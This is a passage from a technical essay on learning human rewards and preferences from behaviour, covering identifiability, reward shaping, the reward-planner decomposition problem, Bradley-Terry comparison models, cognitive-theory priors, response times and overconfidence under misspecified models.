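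Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that the anchor does not limit the behaviour the model can fit, but this also makes a wrong anchor hard to notice. Suppose going home from the pool without a swim disappoints the commuter and really has a reward of −1. The learner then overvalues reaching the pool by 1 and undervalues the turn towards it by 0.9. The model still fits every drive, and the error appears only when someone moves the pool.

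A second remedy is to restrict the form of the reward. If the learner assumes that rewards belong to places and not to turns, it cannot assign the commuter a reward of 9 for turning left. More generally, a weighted sum of a few known features has far fewer unknowns than a table with a separate reward for every state and action. But the restriction can be false. If a commuter enjoys driving on a winding road, a learner that assigns rewards only to places will attribute that enjoyment to the destination.

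It is also possible to watch the same person, or people with the same reward, in two environments. If the learner had seen the commuter after the diversion, it could have rejected the shaped reward at once. In general, suppose that a wrong reward differs from the true one by a term built from $h$ in the first environment. To survive in the second, it must also differ by a term built from some other function $g$, with

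$$h(s) - \gamma E_1[h(s')\mid s,a] = g(s) - \gamma E_2[g(s')\mid s,a]$$

for every state and action, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are averages over the transitions in the two environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that if this equation forces $h$ or $g$ to be constant, the two environments together identify the reward up to a constant.

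That condition is difficult to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the values of $h$ and $g$ as unknowns, two for each state, and count how many of the equations are independent. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when that count is one less than the number of unknowns. They generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions. Every pair had 36 unknowns and the required 35 independent equations. Changing how often a simulated walker slipped on a grid of 100 squares was also enough to identify the reward, as was observing two walkers who differed only in how heavily they discounted the future. The test needs accurate transition probabilities, because small errors can make equations look independent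 when they are not.

But no number of environments is enough if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather. The commuter may hate rain, but if no road takes her out of it, her dislike does not affect her choice of road. A learner could add any reward or penalty for rain and fit her behaviour equally well in every town. The added term would not change predictions of her route, but it matters to someone deciding whether she would be better off in a drier city.

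Rolland and colleagues simulated a similar case, a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for external reasons. With two environments and 400 states, they needed 799 independent equations but had only 552. When they assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly. This assumption was true because they had built it into the simulation, but they would have had to justify it for a real firm.

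The method also requires the reward to be the same in both environments. It would fail in Rust's example of welfare reform, where the government changes the stigma of claiming welfare as well as the rules, because the learner would attribute the effects of a change in preferences to a change in circumstances.

### Predictions that survive

Some predictions come out right under every reward that fits. Follow the commuter along any path and add up the discounted shaping terms:

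$$(\gamma h(s_1) - h(s_0)) + \gamma(\gamma h(s_2)-h(s_1)) + \dots = -h(s_0)$$

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. Two decision rules that start in the same place therefore gain or lose the same amount, so the difference between their values does not change. In the table above, always turning left beats always turning right by 8.1 under all three rewards, as long as the road still leads to the pool. van der Laan and colleagues use this to show that the log-probability estimate is still useful. For example, a clinic could use the logarithms of its doctors' choice probabilities to compare two treatment rules by the doctors' own standards, without identifying their reward function.

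The same holds when someone removes an option. If the council closes one of several roads at a junction, any reward in the family correctly predicts how she will choose among the others. If the council sends that road somewhere new, the rewards give different predictions. A toll also leaves the predictions correct if the learner knows how much reward a pound is worth to her, because subtracting a known amount from an action's reward leaves the shaping term unchanged. Doubling the pleasure of the pool does not, because the shaped reward in the example assigns no reward to the pool. Comparisons of decision rules under a different discount factor are also unreliable in general.

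Economists have worked out which questions need a unique reward, so an analyst can check whether the intended use needs one. Rawat and Rust quote Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who described their results as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism". But these guarantees cover only the ambiguity in $h$. If the Boltzmann model is wrong, the comparison of treatment rules can be wrong too.

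### The ant with two disabled legs

In 2018 Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published an early demonstration of this problem in machine learning. They compared two ways of learning from an expert. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner practises fooling it. The classifier's output works as a reward during training, but it depends on how actions lead to states in the training environment. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), splits the classifier's score into two parts:

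$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The hope is that $h$ will absorb whatever depends on the environment and leave $g$ as a reward that works elsewhere.

In the test, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. According to Rawat and Rust, the ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while the reward learned by AIRL let the ant develop a new crawling gait. A reward for getting somewhere still applies to a damaged body, unlike a habit of moving four legs in a certain order.

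The experiment shows that a well-chosen assumption can help, but not that adversarial training finds true rewards in general. According to Kang, the guarantee requires that the true reward depend only on the state, that the outcome of each action be certain, and that training reach its exact optimum. The states must also be linked closely enough for the learner to compare them all. In the fork example, AIRL could learn that the pool is worth 9 more than the café, but it would learn nothing about a car park that nobody had driven to. If any of these four conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. A reward for forward movement comes fairly close to meeting them, but most human choices do not, because people care about what they do as well as where they end up.

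### Separating values from mistakes

So far the learner has been given the rule that turns the commuter's reward into choices. Without this rule, the problem becomes much worse.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a reward paired with a planner. The planner is the most general form of human model, a procedure that turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. They assume that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every state. The learner must then split this behaviour into a reward and a planner.

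Rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions. For any reward, there is a planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore its input and always return that behaviour. A learner must therefore rule out some planners before it can rule out any rewards. An assistant cannot avoid the problem by hedging, because whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake.

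Any inference fails if every explanation is allowed, so the result alone is not surprising. Scientists usually deal with this by preferring simpler explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong's more important claim is that preferring simplicity does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and construct several explanations for which simpler alternatives are hard to find.

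| Planner | Reward | What this would mean for the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns her actual behaviour | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and drives out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, every time |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She does the worst thing for herself, every time |
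| Her real planner with its input reversed | Her real reward with its sign reversed | She wants to get home late and plans so badly that she arrives early |

The pairs in the top three rows are about as simple as any explanation of the commuter's behaviour can be. Any pair that explains her behaviour can generate it, by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Given the behaviour, a programmer could write down each of these three pairs in a few extra lines. A realistic account has to include more, such as how much she cares about the view and how badly she misjudges traffic.

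Mindermann and Armstrong offer that last step as a conjecture. They argue that a realistic pair must specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair would have to account for such details. They add that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. The conjecture is plausible but hard to make precise, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic pair is very short.

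The bottom row of the table does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes almost no extra code in any ordinary programming language, so the realistic pair and its mirror image are about equally simple. A learner that prefers simpler explanations therefore cannot tell whether the commuter wants to get home early or late. An assistant that chose wrongly would work as hard as it could against what she wants.

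Observing behaviour in additional environments helped with shaping, but it does not help here. A man who looks at his phone in bed every night, at home or away, tired or not, may value doing so or may be unable to stop. Both explanations can predict the same behaviour in every situation an experimenter could arrange. If he says in the morning that he regrets it, his statement is also behaviour, and the learner needs a reason to trust it over what he does at night.

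People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable value or a mistake, and call these normative assumptions. For example, people might assume that a choice someone made after misreading a sign is poor evidence of what they want. A learner cannot derive such assumptions from observation alone, so someone has to supply them. Even methods that learn people's biases from data need an initial assumption, such as that people are close to rational.

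### The easy problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument informally in his essay "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how she would answer any question. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation of what she wants, and he considers even this far from solved.

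If the aim is to match an expert, Christiano argues, an accurate model of the expert is enough, and prediction error is a good measure of progress. But people also want AI systems to make better decisions than any available human, and a perfect model of the expert would reproduce the expert's mistakes. To do better, the system has to separate those mistakes from the rest of the expert's behaviour, which depends entirely on its model of human error. "The error model isn't an afterthought", Christiano writes, "it's the main affair." Predictive accuracy cannot be used to choose that model, because two models can predict behaviour equally well but classify different choices as mistakes.

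Christiano allows an exception for narrow tasks. Someone driving from one place to another behaves roughly rationally, and a simple model of error is roughly right, so a learner can recover a usable reward. He doubts this would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks progress in cognitive science might show that the question has no well-defined answer, since evolution did not build people as rational agents with noise added.

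This may be too pessimistic about intermediate cases. An assistant does not need a complete theory of human error to notice that someone typed the wrong postcode, and many useful corrections are of this kind. But these corrections work because nearly everyone agrees about them, so they give little guidance where people disagree about whether a choice was a mistake. A system that designs cities would face many such choices.

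### Welfare without a theory of the mind

Economists met the same difficulty in judging policies for people whose choices are inconsistent. Suppose a worker contributes 3 percent of her salary to a pension when the form is pre-filled with 3 percent, and 8 percent when it is pre-filled with 8 percent. On a blank form she writes 8 percent. She never chooses to contribute nothing. Which contribution is best for her?

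Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to answer such questions without a model of how she decides. They treat details such as the pre-filled number as conditions that affect choices but should not affect welfare. One option is then better than another if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the conditions. By this test, both 3 and 8 percent are better than nothing, but neither is better than the other. The ranking never contains a cycle, even if her choices do, but it leaves many pairs unranked, often the ones a policymaker most needs to compare.

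In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014), Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti argued for the opposite approach, which is to model the process that produced inconsistent choices before using them to learn about welfare. If the worker leaves pre-filled forms alone because changing them is a nuisance, her choice on the blank form is the informative one, and 8 percent is better for her. A model can also correct a ranking that looks unambiguous. Suppose the best pension fund is on the second page of a list and she never turns the page. Because she never chooses that fund, the model-free test ranks it below every fund she does choose, but an economist with a model of attention would not.

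Bernheim and Rangel answer this by allowing the analyst to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, and someone who never turned the page did not know what was on it. But deciding which choices to discard requires a view about how she makes decisions, so the analyst still relies on part of the model when selecting the data. The model-based approach is also weak because rival models can fit the same choices. For example, she may have copied the 8 percent from an example on the blank form.

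In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, both sides rely on normative assumptions. Bernheim and Rangel assume that consistent choice is a sign of welfare. This rules out the possibility that the commuter wants to be late, but also the possibility that someone makes the same mistake every time. Their assumption is weaker than a full model, and probably safer for an analyst who can leave a question open. But a reward function scores every option, so it ranks even the many pairs that their test would leave unranked. A learner could keep to their standard by recording only the unambiguous comparisons and asking the person about the rest, though it would then need a model of how the person answers.

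## How much data structure saves

Some facts about a person's values can't be learned from any amount of observation. Others can be learned eventually, but the learner may run out of data first. A model of the person can reduce the amount of data needed, by a factor of 50 or more in some cases and by almost nothing in others, depending on what the learner is predicting and how wrong the model is.

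### Fewer numbers to estimate

Suppose a company wants to predict how people would choose between any two of 100 chatbot answers. There are 4,950 pairs, and a learner that assumes nothing must estimate a separate probability for each. Estimating one probability near a half with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 comparisons, so estimating all of them takes about 495,000. The Bradley-Terry model replaces these probabilities with 100 scores, of which only 99 are free because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. If the model is right, about 10,000 comparisons give the same accuracy on average, since each comparison of two answers also helps to predict how they would fare against the other 98.

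If the model is wrong, its predictions keep an error that no amount of data removes. A standard regression calculation shows when the saving outweighs this error. Suppose a learner has $n$ observations, each with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Every parameter it fits adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the average squared error of its predictions. A structured model with $k$ parameters and a flexible one with $m$ parameters then have errors of

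$$\text{structured: } b^2 + \frac{k\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{flexible: } \frac{m\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $b^2$ is the average squared error that the structured model would still make with unlimited data. The flexible model has no such term because the calculation supposes that it can represent the truth. The structured model is more accurate as long as

$$n < \frac{(m-k)\,\sigma^2}{b^2}.$$

With $k=5$, $m=500$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $b^2=0.05$, the crossover comes at $495/0.05 = 9{,}900$ observations.

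| Observations | Error of structured model | Error of flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.500 |
| 9,900 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

Error depends on the square of the bias, so a structured model that is typically half as far from the truth keeps its advantage for four times as many observations, up to 39,600.

Nobody knows $b^2$ in advance, but a learner can look for the crossover by training both models on growing shares of its data and testing them on the rest. Parameter counts are also only a rough guide. Engineers usually penalise flexible models for extreme parameter values, which makes the models behave as if they had fewer parameters. A structural model can also have many parameters. The Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe has more than three for every trip in its data, yet it assumes that drivers choose routes according to a reward.

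A simulation in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows the leftover error. One simulated population followed the Bradley-Terry model and the other did not, but both had the same best-fitting scores. Going from 128 comparisons to 131,072 cut the average error in predicted probabilities from 0.069 to 0.028 for the first population, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 for the second.

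The crossover rule applies only when new data resemble the training data, because both errors are averages over the situations in which the learner observed people. If the commuter's usual bridge closes, for example, the flexible model's error might not shrink as $n$ grows, and the structured model's error could be much larger or smaller than $b^2$.

### When the saving nearly disappears

If the company only wants to rank the answers, it may not need all 4,950 probabilities. It can score each answer by how often it beats a randomly chosen rival, which leaves 100 numbers to estimate even without a human model. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses a method that compares each item with random rivals, keeps a margin of error around its win rate, and stops testing it once its place in the ranking is clear.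 The paper proves that even a method given the exact Bradley-Terry formula can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no choice is close to certain.

Most of the comparisons go towards averaging out the noise in people's choices, and the Bradley-Terry formula does not reduce that noise. Suppose there are only two answers and one wins 55 percent of the time. A majority vote needs about 270 comparisons to have a 95 percent chance of picking the winner. Assuming Bradley-Terry would not lower that number, because the formula fits any win rate between two items.

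Structure helps much more when choices are nearly certain. If A always beats B and B always beats C, a learner that assumes a consistent order doesn't need to compare A with C. It can find the best of $n$ items by sorting, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to $n \log n$. The assumption-free method needs a number proportional to $n^2 \log n$, which is roughly 100 times as many for 100 items, ignoring constants.

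But this gain is fragile. Heckel and colleagues simulated ten items that followed Bradley-Terry, then replaced a growing share of the probabilities with random numbers. Even small changes made two methods built on such assumptions much more likely to pick the wrong item as best, while the assumption-free method kept working. The paper acknowledges that those two methods were not designed for such data, but people using them rarely know how far their data depart from the formula.

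A company that does want the whole table of probabilities could try a weaker assumption. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies "strong stochastic transitivity", which requires only that if A ranks above B, then A beats any third item at least as often as B does. This allows patterns that no model with one score per item can produce. In the paper's example, buyers always choose a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre of fuel than the other, and otherwise decide on comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 in 75 percent of choices, and car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5 percent. With one score per car, the gap between 1 and 2 would have to be larger than the gap between 3 and 4, so 1 would beat 3 more often than 2 beats 4. But 1 beats 3 in 87.5 percent of choices, and 2 beats 4 every time.

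Suppose people compare each pair of $n$ items once. Under Bradley-Terry, the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities falls in proportion to $1/n$. Shah and colleagues prove that the best possible method achieves the same rate under strong transitivity, to within a factor of $\log^2 n$. So most of the saving comes from assuming a consistent order, and the exact shape of the logistic curve adds little.

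However, their method for achieving this rate searches every possible ordering, and 100 items have more than $10^{157}$ orderings. With a fast alternative, the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore saves computation as well as data, and saving computation may be the better reason to use it.

If the learner makes the still weaker assumption that the higher-ranked item wins at least half the time, the worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumption, because the result for one pair gives very little information about any other. Data with cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, need a different kind of structure. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) drops the ordering and assumes that the table of probabilities is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few hidden attributes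 of each item mostly determine the probabilities.

### Which comparisons the learner has

Developers can't use scores for 100 existing answers to score a new one, so they make the reward a function of an answer's features. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the learner estimates $d$ weights however many answers there are. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that under the Bradley-Terry model, the error in these weights shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the error.

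This guarantee has two limitations. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because people almost always choose an answer that is far better than the alternative, and near-unanimous choices give little information about how much better it is. The guarantee also bounds error only along the feature differences that appear in the comparisons. If both answers in every pair were equally polite, the data would contain no information about the weight on politeness.

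A system that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward can therefore do badly even when its estimates are good on average. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which this system loses at least 0.1 in expected reward however many comparisons it collects. The loss comes from rarely compared options. For example, an option that has won its only comparison gets the highest score the model allows. They analyse a remedy called pessimism, which ranks options by the lowest reward consistent with the data. The loss then shrinks at the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate, as long as the comparisons cover the features of the best options. Their analysis also gives a reason for the common practice of penalising a language model for moving far from its original behaviour during training.

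More structure can also yield more information from the same annotations. For InstructGPT, one of its early models trained on human feedback, OpenAI asked people to rank several answers and then treated each ranking as a set of separate pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting each ranking as a whole, with a version of the same exponential formula, gives more precise estimates on large datasets if the formula holds.

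Pukdee and colleagues describe the value of a set of comparisons in terms of margin and connectivity. The margin is the gap between two answers' true scores, and an estimation error is less likely to reverse their order when the gap is wide. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons determine the score differences needed at test time. For example, it is low if the comparisons only pair jokes with jokes and recipes with recipes, but the learner must choose between a joke and a recipe.

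They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The same number of comparisons under the same human model produced accuracies 8 points apart, so the number of comparisons alone is a poor guide to what a learner will know. Connectivity explains only part of the difference. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but did slightly better, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test.

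### Theory and data in predicting choices

Psychologists have measured the value of structure more directly, by predicting how people choose between gambles. Many of these experiments use a theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). It holds that people roughly estimate each gamble's average payoff and then adjust for a few outcomes they imagine, sometimes focusing on the worst case or treating all outcomes as equally likely. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, BEAST predicts choices by simulating 4,000 people who differ in these tendencies and in how noisy their choices are.

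*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which teams used data on 210 choice problems to predict choices in 60 new ones. Each entry's score was the number of people one would have to observe for their average choice to predict the next person's choice as well as the entry did. The winner, a machine-learning system that took the predictions and component ideas of the behavioural theory BEAST as inputs, scored 23.7. A purely theoretical entry heavily based on BEAST came second with 22.7, not a statistically significant difference. The only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came sixteenth.

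The quality of the theory mattered a great deal. On a subset of problems that suited classical theories, a machine-learning system that took BEAST's predictions as an input scored the equivalent of 16.75 observed people. Prospect theory is the best-known account of how people distort probabilities and weigh losses more than gains. With the best version of it in place of BEAST, the same system scored 7.57.

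The team that won the competition also found a way to start a neural network from a theory and let real data revise it. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) used BEAST to generate artificial answers to tens of thousands of choice problems, trained a network to reproduce those answers, and then continued training it on real choices. On the data from an earlier competition, with fewer than 100 problems to learn from, the mean squared error was 0.074 for an ordinary network, 0.010 for BEAST alone, and 0.005 for the network first trained on BEAST's answers.

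Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems and trained networks on different shares of them to see how this advantage changes with more data. With 1 percent of the training data, or about 100 problems, the network that started from BEAST had an error of 0.016, against 0.039 for one that started from random values. With 4 percent, it was already slightly more accurate than a random forest, another common machine-learning method, trained on all the data. With all the data, the two networks were practically equal, at 0.00945 and 0.00947. The network that started from random values never overtook the other because training on real choices could correct BEAST's mistakes, but it would have overtaken a structured model that stayed fixed.

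Fixed theories did fall behind in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021), which used 9,831 choice problems. The researchers built each theory's assumptions into a neural network that learned everything else from data. They then measured how often each network predicted which gamble most people would choose.

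| Model | Assumption about how people value a gamble | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | They weight the value of each payoff by its true probability | 81.41 |
| Prospect theory | They also distort the probabilities | 82.33 |
| Mixture of theories | They switch between versions of these rules, depending on both gambles | 84.15 |
| Unconstrained network | None | 84.81 |

With only a few hundred problems, cumulative prospect theory, the most popular version of prospect theory, beat the simpler original. With thousands, the original did better. BEAST also performed best on small datasets but fell behind the unconstrained network as the data grew. The mixture of theories performed about as well as that network and needed less data to do well. Since the best theory seemed to depend on the size of the experiment, some earlier conclusions about how people choose may partly reflect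 how few problems psychologists could test.

The same pattern appears when people play against an opponent. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games and found that a neural network predicted them better than the leading theories.

Plonsky and colleagues report that their hybrid of BEAST and machine learning also outperforms deep learning models on large datasets. The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), argues that theory can help even when data are plentiful and the theory predicts poorly by itself. A prediction that is wrong in a consistent way is still a useful input, because the learning algorithm can correct it.

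All of these studies measure how well a model predicts choices. A network that starts from BEAST and then learns from real choices no longer contains a separate estimate of what people value.

### Predictions in new settings

Structure has a more lasting advantage when the new situation differs from the old ones. In *Structural Regularization*, Mao and Zheng (2020) simulated auctions, firms entering and leaving markets, and consumer demand. In some cases the simulated people were less rational than the economic model assumed, but statistical models pulled towards that wrong model still predicted much better under new conditions than those fitted to the data alone. Mao and Zheng argue that this advantage does not fade however much data the learner collects under the old conditions. But the economic model has to be informative about how the data arise, which the researchers could ensure in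 a simulation.

Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues tested the idea in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), using real data on the sure amounts of money that people considered as good as various lotteries. Black-box algorithms predicted these amounts better than economic models when the training and test data came from the same domain, such as one group of people or one set of lotteries. The economic models were more reliable in new domains.

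A black-box model could go wrong on prizes larger than those in its training data. Suppose a random forest learns from lotteries with prizes of up to $100. It predicts by averaging the answers to similar lotteries in its data, so it will value a lottery with a $1,000 prize as if the prize were about $100. An economic model will still predict that people pay more for the larger prize, even if it estimates their attitude to risk poorly.

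Recent work suggests that theory may not be necessary for transfer. Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models do, and that it generalises to altered tasks and new domains. But Centaur also drew on what the original language model had learned from a vast amount of human writing. An algorithm fitted to a few hundred lottery valuations lacks that prior knowledge.

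### Learning from how long people take

A human model can also use data that learners usually throw away, such as how long a person takes to decide. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. The drift-diffusion model explains this by treating a decision as a process in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold in favour of one option. The evidence drifts towards the better option, and does so faster when the difference in reward is larger.

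Let $\Delta$ be the difference in reward, and suppose that evidence drifts at a rate of $\Delta/2$, with noise of variance 1 per unit of time, until it reaches $+1$ or $-1$. The person then chooses the first option with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. Let $Y$ be $+1$ if she chooses the first option and $-1$ if she chooses the second, and let $T$ be the time she takes. Their averages are

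$$E[Y] = \tanh(\Delta/2), \qquad E[T] = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{\Delta/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \frac{2\,E[Y]}{E[T]}.$$

Decision times are most informative when preferences are strong. If $\Delta = 6$, people choose the worse option about 25 times in 10,000, and if $\Delta = 8$, about 3 times. To tell these cases apart by two standard errors, a learner that sees only choices needs roughly 2,200 comparisons. The average decision times are 0.33 and 0.25, which differ enough that about 20 timed comparisons are enough. Timing adds little when preferences are weak, because the average time hardly changes when $\Delta$ is near zero.

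Using response times addresses the first limitation of the guarantee for linear rewards. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that the error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. The paper also tests the method on preferences between images.

How much response times help depends on how accurately the learner models what annotators spend that time on. Suppose annotators compare two answers with the same reference answer. The short one is better than the reference by 2 and the long one by 2.4, but the long one takes an extra 0.5 units of time to read. A learner that ignores reading time will treat the delay as indecision. It will estimate the long answer's advantage as 1.4 and rank it below the short one, and more timed comparisons will not correct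 the order.

People prefer the long answer to the reference 92 percent of the time and the short answer to the reference 88 percent of the time, so choices alone would eventually have ranked the two answers correctly. A learner can therefore check the timing model by estimating the rewards with and without response times. If the gap between the two estimates persists as data accumulate, the timing model is wrong, and the learner can measure reading time separately or go back to choices alone.

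## How more data makes a wrong model more confident

The learner that mistakes reading time for indecision grows more certain of its wrong ranking as it collects more comparisons. This can happen to any learner with a wrong model of how people choose. Its estimate usually settles on the reward that best predicts people's actual choices under that model, and its margin of error shrinks around that reward.

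### The closest wrong reward

Statisticians measure "closest" with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Imagine a forecaster who states a probability for each possible choice and is later scored by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The divergence is how much worse the forecaster scores per choice, on average, than someone who knows the true probabilities. It is zero if the forecaster has them right and positive otherwise. When a rater picks one of two answers with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the divergence is

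$$D = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For $p = 0.45$ and $q = 0.6$ it is about 0.046.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a reward, chooses the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as choosing the forecaster with the best total score. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) show that the average score approaches a constant minus the divergence as data accumulate, so the best score goes to the reward with the lowest divergence. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), by the econometrician Halbert White, shows that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be right for the quantity the researcher cares about. Statisticians call this limit the pseudo-true value, and in reward learning it is the best-fitting wrong reward.

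A Bayesian learner ends up in the same place. If two rewards have divergences $D_1$ and $D_2$, then after $n$ choices the data favour the first by odds of roughly

$$e^{\,n(D_2-D_1)}.$$

With divergences of 0.05 and 0.06, the odds in favor of the closer reward are about 2.7 to 1 after 100 choices and 22,000 to 1 after 1,000. Both rewards are wrong, but the formula depends only on the difference between their divergences. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when there is a single closest point, the posterior narrows around it in the shape of a bell curve, under fairly mild conditions.

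*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that when several points in the model tie for the best fit, the posterior need not settle on any of them. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers, but the learner's model allows only that 60 percent prefer the first or 60 percent prefer the second. Each vote shifts the odds between these two hypotheses by a factor of 1.5. After 10,000 votes, a surplus of 100 for one answer is ordinary, and it produces odds of more than $10^{17}$ to 1 that 60 percent prefer that answer. The learner is nearly always almost certain, but the answer it favours can change as votes come in.

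The best-fitting wrong reward also depends on which comparisons a company collects. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training minimises the average divergence between true and predicted preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. If most of the comparisons are between A and B or between B and C, A gets the highest score. If most are between B and C or between C and A, B gets the highest score, even though the raters are the same.

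### Raters who sometimes check

Suppose raters compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one. Half the time they check the facts and pick the correct answer with probability 0.9. Otherwise they pick the longer one. Real raters' mistakes are less tidy, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. The correct answer wins $0.5 \times 0.9 = 45$ percent of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry infers a reward difference of

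$$\log\frac{0.45}{0.55} = -0.20,$$

which makes the wrong answer the better one. A model that includes the checking rate divides 0.45 by 0.5 to recover the 0.9, and infers $\log(0.9/0.1) = +2.20$.

| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry estimate and standard error | Probability under Bradley-Terry that the correct answer is better | Estimate and standard error with the checking rate known |
|---|---|---|---|
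| 100 | −0.20 ± 0.20 | 16% | 2.20 ± 1.11 |
| 1,000 | −0.20 ± 0.06 | 0.08% | 2.20 ± 0.35 |
| 10,000 | −0.20 ± 0.02 | under 1 in $10^{22}$ | 2.20 ± 0.11 |

The table assumes that the correct answer wins exactly 45 percent of the time in the data and that the learner starts with no view about which answer is better. Both models predict this win rate perfectly, so more comparisons of the same pair cannot show which model is right. The wrong model's standard error is also less than a fifth of the right model's, because it treats every choice as a considered judgement, although half the choices carry no information about correctness. A developer who chose the model with the smaller standard error would therefore choose the wrong one.

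Comparing more answers makes the mistake detectable in principle. Suppose we add a long correct answer that is just as good as the short correct one, and raters who don't check choose at random between answers of equal length. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three win rates exactly, but the best set comes very close.

| Pair | True win rate of the first answer | Bradley-Terry prediction |
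|---|---|---|
| Short correct against long wrong | 45% | 44.6% |
| Short correct against long correct | 25% | 25.4% |
| Long correct against long wrong | 70% | 70.4% |

If each pair were compared equally often, a standard test of fit would need about 130,000 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the discrepancy. Long before then, the learner would be practically certain that the short correct answer is the worst of the three.

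### What robust standard errors correct

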